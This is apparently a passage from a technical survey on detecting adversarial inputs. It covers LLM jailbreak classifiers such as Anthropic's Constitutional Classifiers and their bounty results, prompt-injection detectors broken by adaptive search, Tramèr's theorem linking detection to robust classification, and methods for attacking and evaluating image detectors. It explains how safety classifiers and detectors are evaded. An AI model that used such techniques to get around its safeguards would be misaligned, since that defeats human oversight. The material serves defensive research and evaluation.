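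Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the harmful part may come late. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens to smooth out spikes, then weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the smoothed score. If three positions in a harmful exchange have smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the weighting heavily penalises confident false alarms.

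When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The probe's threshold can be low, because a false alarm uses only some extra computing time. But an attack the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the classifier stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93% of all attacks.

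In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or 500 per million. If 100 of every million exchanges were attacks and the system caught them all, 400 of those 500 refusals would still be mistakes.

The next table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk jailbreak gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

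| System | Relative cost | Refusals in real traffic | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Still, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions.

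The bounty programme missed weaknesses that better-equipped attackers could find. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. They do not report a comparable result for the final system.

More recent public evidence is limited. In July, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, in over 99% of cases. This result is for an attack that was already known. In December, a Greek news report, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), included a researcher's claim that a method of bypassing the protections on Anthropic's chatbots, described in July, still worked. The claim is weak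 evidence about the chatbots' weapons classifiers, because a method that bypasses general protections might not defeat them.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the detectors they attacked within a few dozen queries, while Constitutional Classifiers had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Nasr and colleagues did not attack Constitutional Classifiers, but the difference still needs explaining.

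Feedback may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. Nasr and colleagues' search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which showed when a failed injection was getting closer to success. Anthropic's testers used the model through an ordinary programming interface. They knew something about the design and, in the later tests, had practice questions with marking schemes, but neither paper mentions access to the classifiers' scores. However, the human testers in Nasr and colleagues' competition succeeded in every scenario without seeing detector scores or knowing which defence they faced.

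The defenders also put in different amounts of effort. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that check only the incoming text. Anthropic's final system has a much larger classifier, checks the answer as well as the prompt, and uses the protected model's activations. Its designers could also learn from several rounds of paid attacks.

The definition of harm probably matters most. In AgentDojo, one wrongly sent email counts as a successful attack. The attacker can tailor an injection to that scenario, and the email may look ordinary. Anthropic's testers needed one method that worked on many questions, and every answer had to contain technical detail that a classifier could recognise as dangerous regardless of who asked.

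The 2025 prototype also failed by a stricter standard. The best-protected of its ten questions had four reports that extracted at least half the detail of an unprotected answer, and the least protected had more than 30. Sharma and colleagues argue that such partial successes matter less when a project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Real attackers could retry failed steps or fill the gaps from other sources, and Sharma and colleagues describe this probability model as only illustrative. The argument also does not apply to prompt injection, where one successful step may be enough.

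Disguising a request can make the answer worse, which also favours the defender. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Given this difference, they warn that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

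## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Attackers defeated the image detectors in earlier sections one at a time, usually with an attack designed for each. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that any detector of small changes that withstands attacks up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks half that size. Progress on robust classifiers has been slow, so an excellent result for a detector implies a breakthrough in classification that its designers probably did not make.

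Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. In the first, a classifier labels 90% of images correctly however an attacker changes them within an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Experts would be sceptical, because the best classifier at the time managed about 79%. In the second, for 90% of images, a detector either correctly labels or rejects any version altered within a budget of 8/255. This claim might attract less suspicion, because many researchers considered detection the easier task. The proof shows that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

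### Counting errors when a model can reject

The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is the share of images for which an attacker can find a wrong answer:

R(f) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

Here x is an unaltered image, y its correct label and x̂ an altered version. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

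A detector can also output ⊥, which means "reject". Its robust risk with detection is

R_det(f) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥} ].

Under this definition, a detector makes an error when it rejects an unaltered image, but not when it rejects an altered one. If rejecting unaltered images were not an error, a detector that rejected everything would have a perfect score. Suppose a detector rejects 4 of 100 unaltered photographs and mislabels 5 others. For 21 of the rest, an attacker can find an altered version that the detector accepts and mislabels. The robust risk with detection is (4 + 5 + 21)/100, or 30%, and the robust accuracy with detection is 70%.

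### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr constructs a classifier whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, output its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
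3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a truck. It labels the original "truck" and every altered version within 8/255 either "truck" or ⊥. An attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255 and gives it to the new classifier. If the detector accepts the altered image, the label must be "truck". If the detector rejects it, the search will find at least one accepted image, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the altered one.

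The search might find a different accepted image first. But that image is at most 4/255 from the altered photograph, which is at most 4/255 from the original. By the triangle inequality, it is at most 8/255 from the original, and the detector gives no accepted image within that distance a wrong label. The classifier therefore outputs "truck" whichever accepted image it finds. It also makes no more mistakes on unaltered images than the detector, since it copies the detector's label whenever there is one.

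The same relation holds for error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can detect or correct transmission errors. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message. If two bits of 000 flip to give 011, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. In Tramèr's analogy, unaltered images are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the errors.

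The classifier is far too slow to use. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to search. Gradient descent would be faster but might miss every image that the detector accepts.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label. The detector's robust risk with detection at distance ε is at most β.

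Suppose the classifier is robust on the truck photograph at 4/255, but an attacker finds an altered version within 8/255 that the detector accepts as a cat. Since the detector accepted it, the classifier must label everything within 4/255 of it "cat". The classifier also labels everything within 4/255 of the original "truck". The image halfway between the two is within 4/255 of both and would need both labels, so no such altered version can exist. Tramèr states this theorem for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which always exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms.

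This construction lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the detector rejects every one that lies too close to a boundary. If a classifier is robust on 79% of images at 4/255, the detector correctly labels only 79% of unaltered images, however accurate the original classifier was.

The two theorems together show how much a reject option could help. At 8/255, the classifiers that Tramèr used for comparison correctly classify roughly 65% of CIFAR-10 images. A detector built from a classifier that handles 79% at 4/255 would handle 79% at 8/255, a gain of about 14 percentage points. Any larger gain would require a better classifier at 4/255.

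### What published detectors implied

Few papers on detection report a robust accuracy, but many report the rates needed to estimate one. Tramèr uses the inequality

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate − classification error.

The true figure may be higher because the calculation can subtract the same image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also wrongly flags it. An AUROC alone is not enough for this calculation.

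*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a detector, JTLA, that combines statistical tests on several of a network's layers. Against an attack designed to fool it, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4, JTLA missed at most 19% of attacks at a false alarm rate of at most 20%, and the classifier's error rate was 5%. The implied robust accuracy is 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56%. By the first theorem, there is then a classifier that is 56% accurate under attacks with an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

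Their result on MNIST is even harder to believe, because the budget of 8.9 was much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 1 with a genuine 7, and no detector could recognise that as an attack without also rejecting ordinary 7s.

Tramèr examined 14 detectors in this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any then known. Most of the detectors appeared in earlier sections. The table also includes detectors by Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2019), Ma and Liu (2019), and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019). The last two columns give accuracy under attacks with half the detector's budget.

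| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Implied classifier | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| JTLA | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Lee, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
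| Roth, noise test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu, two conditions | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that one sign of a wrong mathematical proof is that its method would also yield something much stronger, which the authors never discuss. Tramèr compares the check to this sign. None of the papers on these 12 detectors mentions a breakthrough in classification.

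Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as if they described the worst case. For those detectors, the theorem adds little to the simpler objection that the attacks were weak. It is more useful for detectors such as JTLA, whose designers did test an adaptive attack, because it can show that a result is implausible before anyone finds a better attack.

A detector can pass the check and still fail. Roth's noise test was one of only two detectors that passed, but Tramèr and colleagues had already found an attack it never detected. The size of the excess is also a poor guide to how badly a detector fails. Yu's detector exceeded the best classifier by only two percentage points, yet it caught none of the images in a later attack.

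### Comparison with newer classifiers

Better classifiers might have made some of the implied results plausible. RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers. It tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, and also accepts results from stronger attacks. In April 2026, the best classifier in its CIFAR-10 table was 73.71% accurate under L-infinity attacks of 8/255, compared with 66.56% for the best entry from March 2021.

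No classifier in that table has yet matched three of the implied results for CIFAR-10. Lee's detector implies 81% accuracy at 10/255, and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's implies 80% at 13/255. A classifier's accuracy cannot rise when the attacker gets a larger budget, so none of the ranked classifiers can exceed 73.71% at those distances. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255, but even without an attack, no classifier in the table exceeds 95.23%. These figures do not cover the claims about L2 attacks or ImageNet.

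By contrast, there is no such reason to doubt the results for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's adversarially trained verifier. Its miss rate on CIFAR-10 is 57.2%, so the formula gives a robust accuracy of less than 38% at 4/255, far below what ordinary robust classifiers achieve.

### Certified detectors

Weak attacks cannot inflate the results of certified defences, which rest on proofs. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) built a certified detector by adding an "abstain" class to a classifier. The network succeeds on an altered image if it outputs either the original class or "abstain". As *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) explains, training minimises

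L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural.

L_natural is the loss on unaltered images, and L_robust is the worst-case loss on altered images without the abstain class. L_abstain is the smaller of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss, so the network can reduce it either by labelling an altered image correctly or by abstaining. Interval bounds, which GOOD also uses, put an upper limit on the worst-case losses.

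Tramèr compares this detector with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020). Both columns give certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Detector's L∞ budget | Detector | Classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The close match supports the idea that a reject option lets a defence withstand about twice the perturbation budget. But the match comes from only one pair of methods, and Tramèr notes that the argument is weaker for certified defences. Unlimited computing time would clearly help with certification, because a designer could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

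The detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues is also fast to run, unlike the one in Tramèr's proof. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, look for another fast route from classifier to detector. They use the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the logits can move for each unit of change in the image. If q is the lead of the top logit over the next, an altered image x̂ with the wrong label must satisfy

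q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

for an L2 budget of ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, an attack can shift the lead by at most 0.71. If the original photograph has a lead of 0.5, the wrong label's lead can be at most 0.21. A detector that rejects every image with a lead of 0.71 or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget.

No one can calculate a useful value of L for most ordinary networks, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate it near each input. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 0.5, their detectors caught every attack tested, but one version also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training cut this false alarm rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

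The high false alarm rate is roughly what the converse theorem predicts. A detector built for a budget of 0.5 rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any input within 0.25 of it, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed an average distortion of about 0.2.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report that 62–82% of the attacks on the ordinary network were both rejected and formally certified. But checking the condition for certification requires the original image, which the researchers had in their experiment but a defender would not have for a new input.

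### Whether computing time can buy robustness

The classifier in the first theorem is so slow that a detector's designers could reply that it would be no breakthrough. Perhaps robust classification is easy with unlimited computing time.

Tramèr doubts this, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task of telling bell curves apart, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. Adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and it uses its extra computing time only after training.

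Experiments on images mostly support Tramèr. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) reports that Croce and colleagues tested defences that do extra computation on each input, such as cleaning the image before classifying it. Under adaptive attacks, none did better than fixed models, though all took longer to run. RobustBench cannot settle the question, because its rules exclude models that run an optimisation while classifying.

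Gluch and colleagues prove that extra computation can help in at least one case. They construct an artificial task in which every correct answer continues a long step-by-step calculation. An attacker can feed a model's answers back to it as new questions until it can no longer continue the calculation. The model cannot recognise these questions as unusual because encryption hides how far the calculation has gone. Any fixed model with a limited training budget eventually fails, but a defender who can compute more after seeing the question can still answer.

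This shows that Tramèr's assumption does not always hold. However, the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on a task with many valid answers, so it gives little reason to expect the assumption to fail for image classifiers that choose among a few labels.

### The cost of rejecting small changes

Tramèr's definition doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting altered images, even when the change is negligible. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object that this can make a nearly useless detector look good. On MNIST, the detector CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% against L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, and it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits. But for 99.30% of test digits, it rejected some version changed by no more than 0.02. An attacker could use such tiny changes to stop the system from working. In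 a self-driving car, each rejected traffic sign might require a person to take over.

One proposed measure counts a rejection as an error if the change to the input is at most αε, where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, with no credit for rejection.

For tasks with two classes, they also generalise the converse theorem. A designer takes any classifier and rejects inputs within δε of its decision boundary. The resulting robust risk is at most the original classifier's robust risk at distance

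max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes this distance (1 + α)ε/2. With a budget of ε = 8/255 and α = 0, the detector needs a classifier that is robust at 4/255, as in Tramèr's theorem. If rejecting changes of up to 2/255 counts as an error, α is 0.25 and the classifier must be robust at 5/255. The benefit of detection shrinks steadily as α grows and disappears at α = 1, where the classifier must be robust at the full 8/255. For some data, no detector can do better than the (1 + α)ε/2 bound.

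### Inputs and attackers outside the proof

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which requires a true measure of distance, so it does not cover some realistic attacks, such as adversarial patches. A patch is a small area that the attacker can fill with any pattern, like a sticker on a road sign. If one attacker puts a patch in the top left corner of an image and another adds one in the bottom right, the combined change does not fit in any small patch. A detector that withstands single patches may therefore fail on the two-patch images that the proof requires it to handle.

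The theorem also applies only to changes to normal inputs. A picture of a house number is not within 8/255 of any CIFAR-10 photograph, so accepting or rejecting it does not affect the robust risk with detection. GOOD's strong guarantee for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs therefore does not contradict the theorem, even though robust classification remains difficult.

Malicious prompts usually fall outside the theorem for the same reason, since an attacker can write one from scratch. Language models also have far more possible outputs than a classifier has labels. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's answers.

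Robust risk counts every bad image within the budget, whether or not an attacker could find it. A detector could fail by this measure and still be secure against attackers with limited computing power. Digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check, have this kind of security. Valid forgeries exist, but finding one without the secret key would take far too long. Gluch and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues used signatures to build classifiers that withstand attackers with limited computing power, on tasks where no classifier could withstand an unlimited one. The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that examine a user's query history, because their decisions depend on more than the current input.

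Finally, the theorem assumes that the defender fixes the model before the attack. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets the defender see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, some of them altered, before choosing a model. The defender then rejects any input within ε/3 of the decision boundary, a version of Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction. They prove that this approach can greatly reduce the training data needed, although their method may fail to find a suitable model.

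A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. But the 73.9% counts rejected attacks as successes for the defense. By analogy with Tramèr's theorem, a fairer comparison is with ordinary classifiers at 4/255, the best of which reached about 79%.

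## How to test a proposed suspiciousness score

The table compares the eight kinds of score. The last column gives the clearest available result for an attacker who tried to evade the score.

| Basis of the score | What counts as suspicious | Reference data | Strongest attacker tested | What evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Anything a person would notice as wrong | Human ratings | One who could query a program that predicts the ratings | A longer search, which worked for 42 of 61 sentences |
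| Generative model | An unusual probability | Unlabelled normal data | Mostly none, with a few white-box tests | Nothing for many foreign images, which pass unaltered |
| Confidence and features | Low confidence, or features unlike normal ones | A trained classifier, often with its training features | White-box | A change of 1/255 per pixel value |
| Early detectors | Statistical traces of known attacks | Normal images, often with examples of attacks | White-box | Extra distortion, at most about fivefold |
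| Stability | An answer that changes too easily, or resists change too well | Normal images | White-box | Often nothing beyond the original budget |
| Training against attack | Disagreement with a network trained on attacks | Normal data and freshly generated attacks | White-box | About 43% of attacks failed on CIFAR-10 |
| Query history | Close resemblance to earlier queries | A record of recent queries | One who sees only answers and rejections | Under $1 to about $18 in extra queries |
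| Prompt screening | Improbable wording, or resemblance to harmful text | Harmful and harmless examples | Automated search and paid testers | A median of 21 to 46 queries for small detectors, far more for Constitutional Classifiers |

Every score compares an input with some record of what is normal and needs a threshold that trades misses against false alarms. The effort needed to evade detection is measured variously in pixels, dollars and queries, so it can't be used to rank the scores. But it does seem to matter whether the attacker needs what the score measures. Roth's noise test detected the abnormal confidence that common attacks produce, and attackers gave that up without losing anything. Constitutional Classifiers look for dangerous technical detail in the answer, which is what the attacker wants.

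### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the ease of detection depends largely on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Suppose the attacker first commits to a method that doesn't depend on the detector, such as the fast gradient sign method aimed at an undefended classifier. That method alters ordinary photographs in a fixed way, so its output follows a probability distribution. The defender can generate thousands of samples, train a network on them and expect to catch new ones. Several early papers reported near-perfect detection under these conditions.

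If the attacker instead waits for the finished detector and computes the attack from its parameters, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Retraining the detector changes its gradients and therefore the attack, so the retraining samples are immediately out of date. After 25 rounds of retraining, Hosseini and colleagues' detector still caught only 2.9% of new attacks. Gilmer and colleagues think that clearer rules about whether the attacker or the defender moves first might have prevented the cycle of researchers publishing detectors that others soon broke.

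If a detector stays fixed after release, attackers can adapt to it, so a test should let the attacker adapt to the finished detector too. Some defenders can update their detectors. Someone who retrains a spam filter every night can use the attacks seen so far, but the filter may still miss new ones. The value of such updates depends on how much damage an attacker can do between them.

### A procedure

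*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives detailed advice on testing defences. The procedure below draws on that paper and on the recommendations Carlini and Wagner made after breaking the early detectors.

1. Name the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits.
2. Fix the threshold on normal data.
3. Run strong attacks that ignore the detector.
4. Write an attack objective that includes the suspiciousness score.
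5. Vary its weights, loss functions and starting points.
6. Report the joint success rate, and the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.
7. Repeat the test on several datasets.
8. Invite people to attack the system.
9. Release the code and trained models.

A designer can also check at the outset whether the claimed result would imply an implausibly good robust classifier, as Tramèr's theorem allows.

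### The attacker, the threshold and the first attacks

A claim of robustness is testable only if it specifies an attacker. The specification should include the attacker's goal (any wrong label, one particular label or the rejection of legitimate inputs), what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

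The defender may still keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The attacker's computing budget also needs a limit, but a generous one. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours.

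The designer should set the threshold on held-out normal inputs, measure the false alarm rate on a separate set, and keep the threshold fixed when testing on attacks. Both sets have to be large. With 500 normal images, a threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the five highest scores, so a few odd photographs can change it a lot. If attacks are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate may be far too high.

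The next test uses attacks that ignore the detector, because they can rule out weak proposals with little effort. Carlini and Wagner recommend strong iterative attacks, since most detectors that catch the fast gradient sign method or JSMA fail against stronger ones. Passing this test is little evidence that a defence will withstand adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that mark or repeat parts of a prompt so that a language model will ignore planted instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

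Researchers sometimes cite Carlini and Wagner's study to justify testing only against attackers who don't know about the detector. According to Carlini and colleagues, the pair included such attackers only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they regret not making this explicit.

### How much weight to put on evasion

When an attack adds a penalty for detection to its objective, the result can depend heavily on the penalty's weight λ, as it did for a detector called TriScore.

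Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three scores computed from an existing image classifier:

- The first is an energy score, calculated after subtracting each class's average logit.
- The second estimates how close the image's features are to a decision boundary, from the top logit's lead over the next four and how quickly that lead changes with the features.
- The third measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

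For each image, TriScore measures how many standard deviations each score is from its average on normal images, then gives the most weight to the most abnormal score.

Their adaptive attack knows all of this. It makes 40 steps within an L-infinity budget of 4/255, based on the direction

d = ∇J/‖∇J‖ − λ · ∇s/‖∇s‖,

where J is the classifier's loss and s is the suspiciousness score. Dividing by the lengths gives both gradients a length of 1, so λ alone sets the balance between them. The table shows the joint success rate on 2,000 ImageNet photographs at a 5% false alarm rate, for four standard networks. The last column, calculated from their published counts, is the share of photographs that each network mislabelled before any attack.

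| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Mislabelled before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 19.0% |

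A researcher who tried only λ = 4 on ResNet-50 would report that about three quarters of attacks fail, but the same detector stops only 4% of them at λ = 0.25. On Swin-T, an attack that ignored the detector would have a joint success rate of 16.3%, compared with 99.3% for the best weight, so testing with that attack alone would make the detector look even better.

In the last column, the attack's success rate at λ = 4 is almost the same as the share of photographs that the network already got wrong. The attack probably fails at this setting because the search kept the scores low but changed hardly any correct labels.

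As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest is at 120 degrees to the one that lowers the suspiciousness score fastest, so moving in either direction partly reverses progress in the other. A step along d then moves the image 1 − λ/2 towards a wrong label and λ − 1/2 towards a lower score. With λ = 1, both are 0.5. With λ = 4, progress towards a lower score rises to 3.5, but progress towards a wrong label falls to −1, so the image moves back towards its correct label.

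The angle between the directions changes as the image moves, and so does the best weight. A designer should therefore try a wide range of weights and check that the joint success rate falls on both sides of its peak. Gursoy and Mansard did this, and they state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. They ran their attack only once per image, from one starting point, so a more thorough search might succeed more often.

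### Pursuing one aim at a time

An ordinary photograph usually has an acceptable score before an attack begins, so lowering the score further doesn't help the attacker. But a weighted sum still improves as the score falls, so the attack can use up its perturbation budget making the image look far more normal than necessary while the label is still correct. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste" and proposes two ways to avoid it, neither of which needs a weight.

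The selective version checks the classifier's label before every step. If it isn't yet the label the attacker wants, the step pursues only that label. Otherwise, the step only lowers the suspiciousness score. When the two aims conflict, each step may undo the previous one.

The orthogonal version removes the conflicting part of each step. Let u be the direction that makes the fastest progress towards the wrong label, and v the direction that lowers the score fastest. While the label still needs to change, the attack moves along

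u − (u·v / v·v) · v,

which is at right angles to v and so leaves the score unchanged, to a first approximation. Once the label is wrong, u and v swap roles. For an image with two pixels, suppose u is (3, 1) and v is (−2, 0). Moving along u would brighten the first pixel, which raises the suspiciousness score. The formula gives (3, 1) + 1.5 × (−2, 0) = (0, 1), so the attack brightens only the second pixel and still makes progress towards the wrong label.

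Bryniarski and colleagues used both versions on four published detectors. The honeypot detector plants patterns in a network during training that lead attacks to produce recognisable activations. Dense-layer analysis trains a second classifier on the network's activations. The sensitivity detector compares the network's predictions with those of a second network that receives a transformed image. SPAM looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives joint success rates at a 5% false alarm rate and an L-infinity budget of 0.01. Each attack had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

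| Detector | Original test | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| SPAM | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

With a budget of about 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four. The SPAM result is slightly less direct evidence because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that detector's original classifier with a small neural network. The dense-layer analysis results show that neither version is always better. If u and v are nearly opposite, removing the conflict leaves the attack almost no direction to move in, which may explain the orthogonal attack's poor result there. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against using their method on new detectors without first thinking about how those detectors work.

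Tramèr and colleagues prefer to simplify the attack's objective until it matches what the attacker needs. One of their examples is a detector by Yin and colleagues (2020), which has a separate network for each class. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat network accepts or rejects it. Yin and colleagues' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest acceptance score among all the networks for wrong classes. It could therefore use its budget to raise the frog network's score for an image that the classifier had labelled "cat", even though only the cat network's score mattered.

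Yin and colleagues tested their detector unusually carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. To attack it, Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class, made the classifier output it, and then raised only that class's acceptance score. They repeated this for each wrong class and kept the attack that worked best. At a 5% false alarm rate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

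### Misleading gradients

A gradient describes the slope at a single point. When that slope poorly predicts what happens a short distance away, an attack that follows the gradient fails even though adversarial images exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke produced this effect deliberately. It kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image altered which activations were largest, so the loss changed abruptly instead of smoothly. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging gradients from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which showed that adding the defence made adversarial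 training much less effective than it is alone.

Gradient masking can also arise by accident. Another defence applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which mathematically leaves y unchanged. But exp(100) is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the calculation overflows for large outputs and the gradients become unreliable. Attacks on the network succeeded once this step was removed.

Carlini and colleagues describe several results that should make a researcher suspect the gradients:

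- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A larger perturbation budget does not increase the success rate.
- An attack with a very large budget still fails on some images.
- A black-box attack, or plain random noise, succeeds where a white-box attack fails.

When gradients don't help the attacker, the fix depends on the cause. If a detector rounds or counts values, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, as Bryniarski and colleagues did for SPAM. If the system is random, the attacker can average the gradient over its randomness. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a CIFAR-10 defence that randomly deleted pixels and filled them in again. Averaging over 40 random deletions at each step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. Attacks that use only the system's outputs don't need its gradients, but they often do badly against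 random systems.

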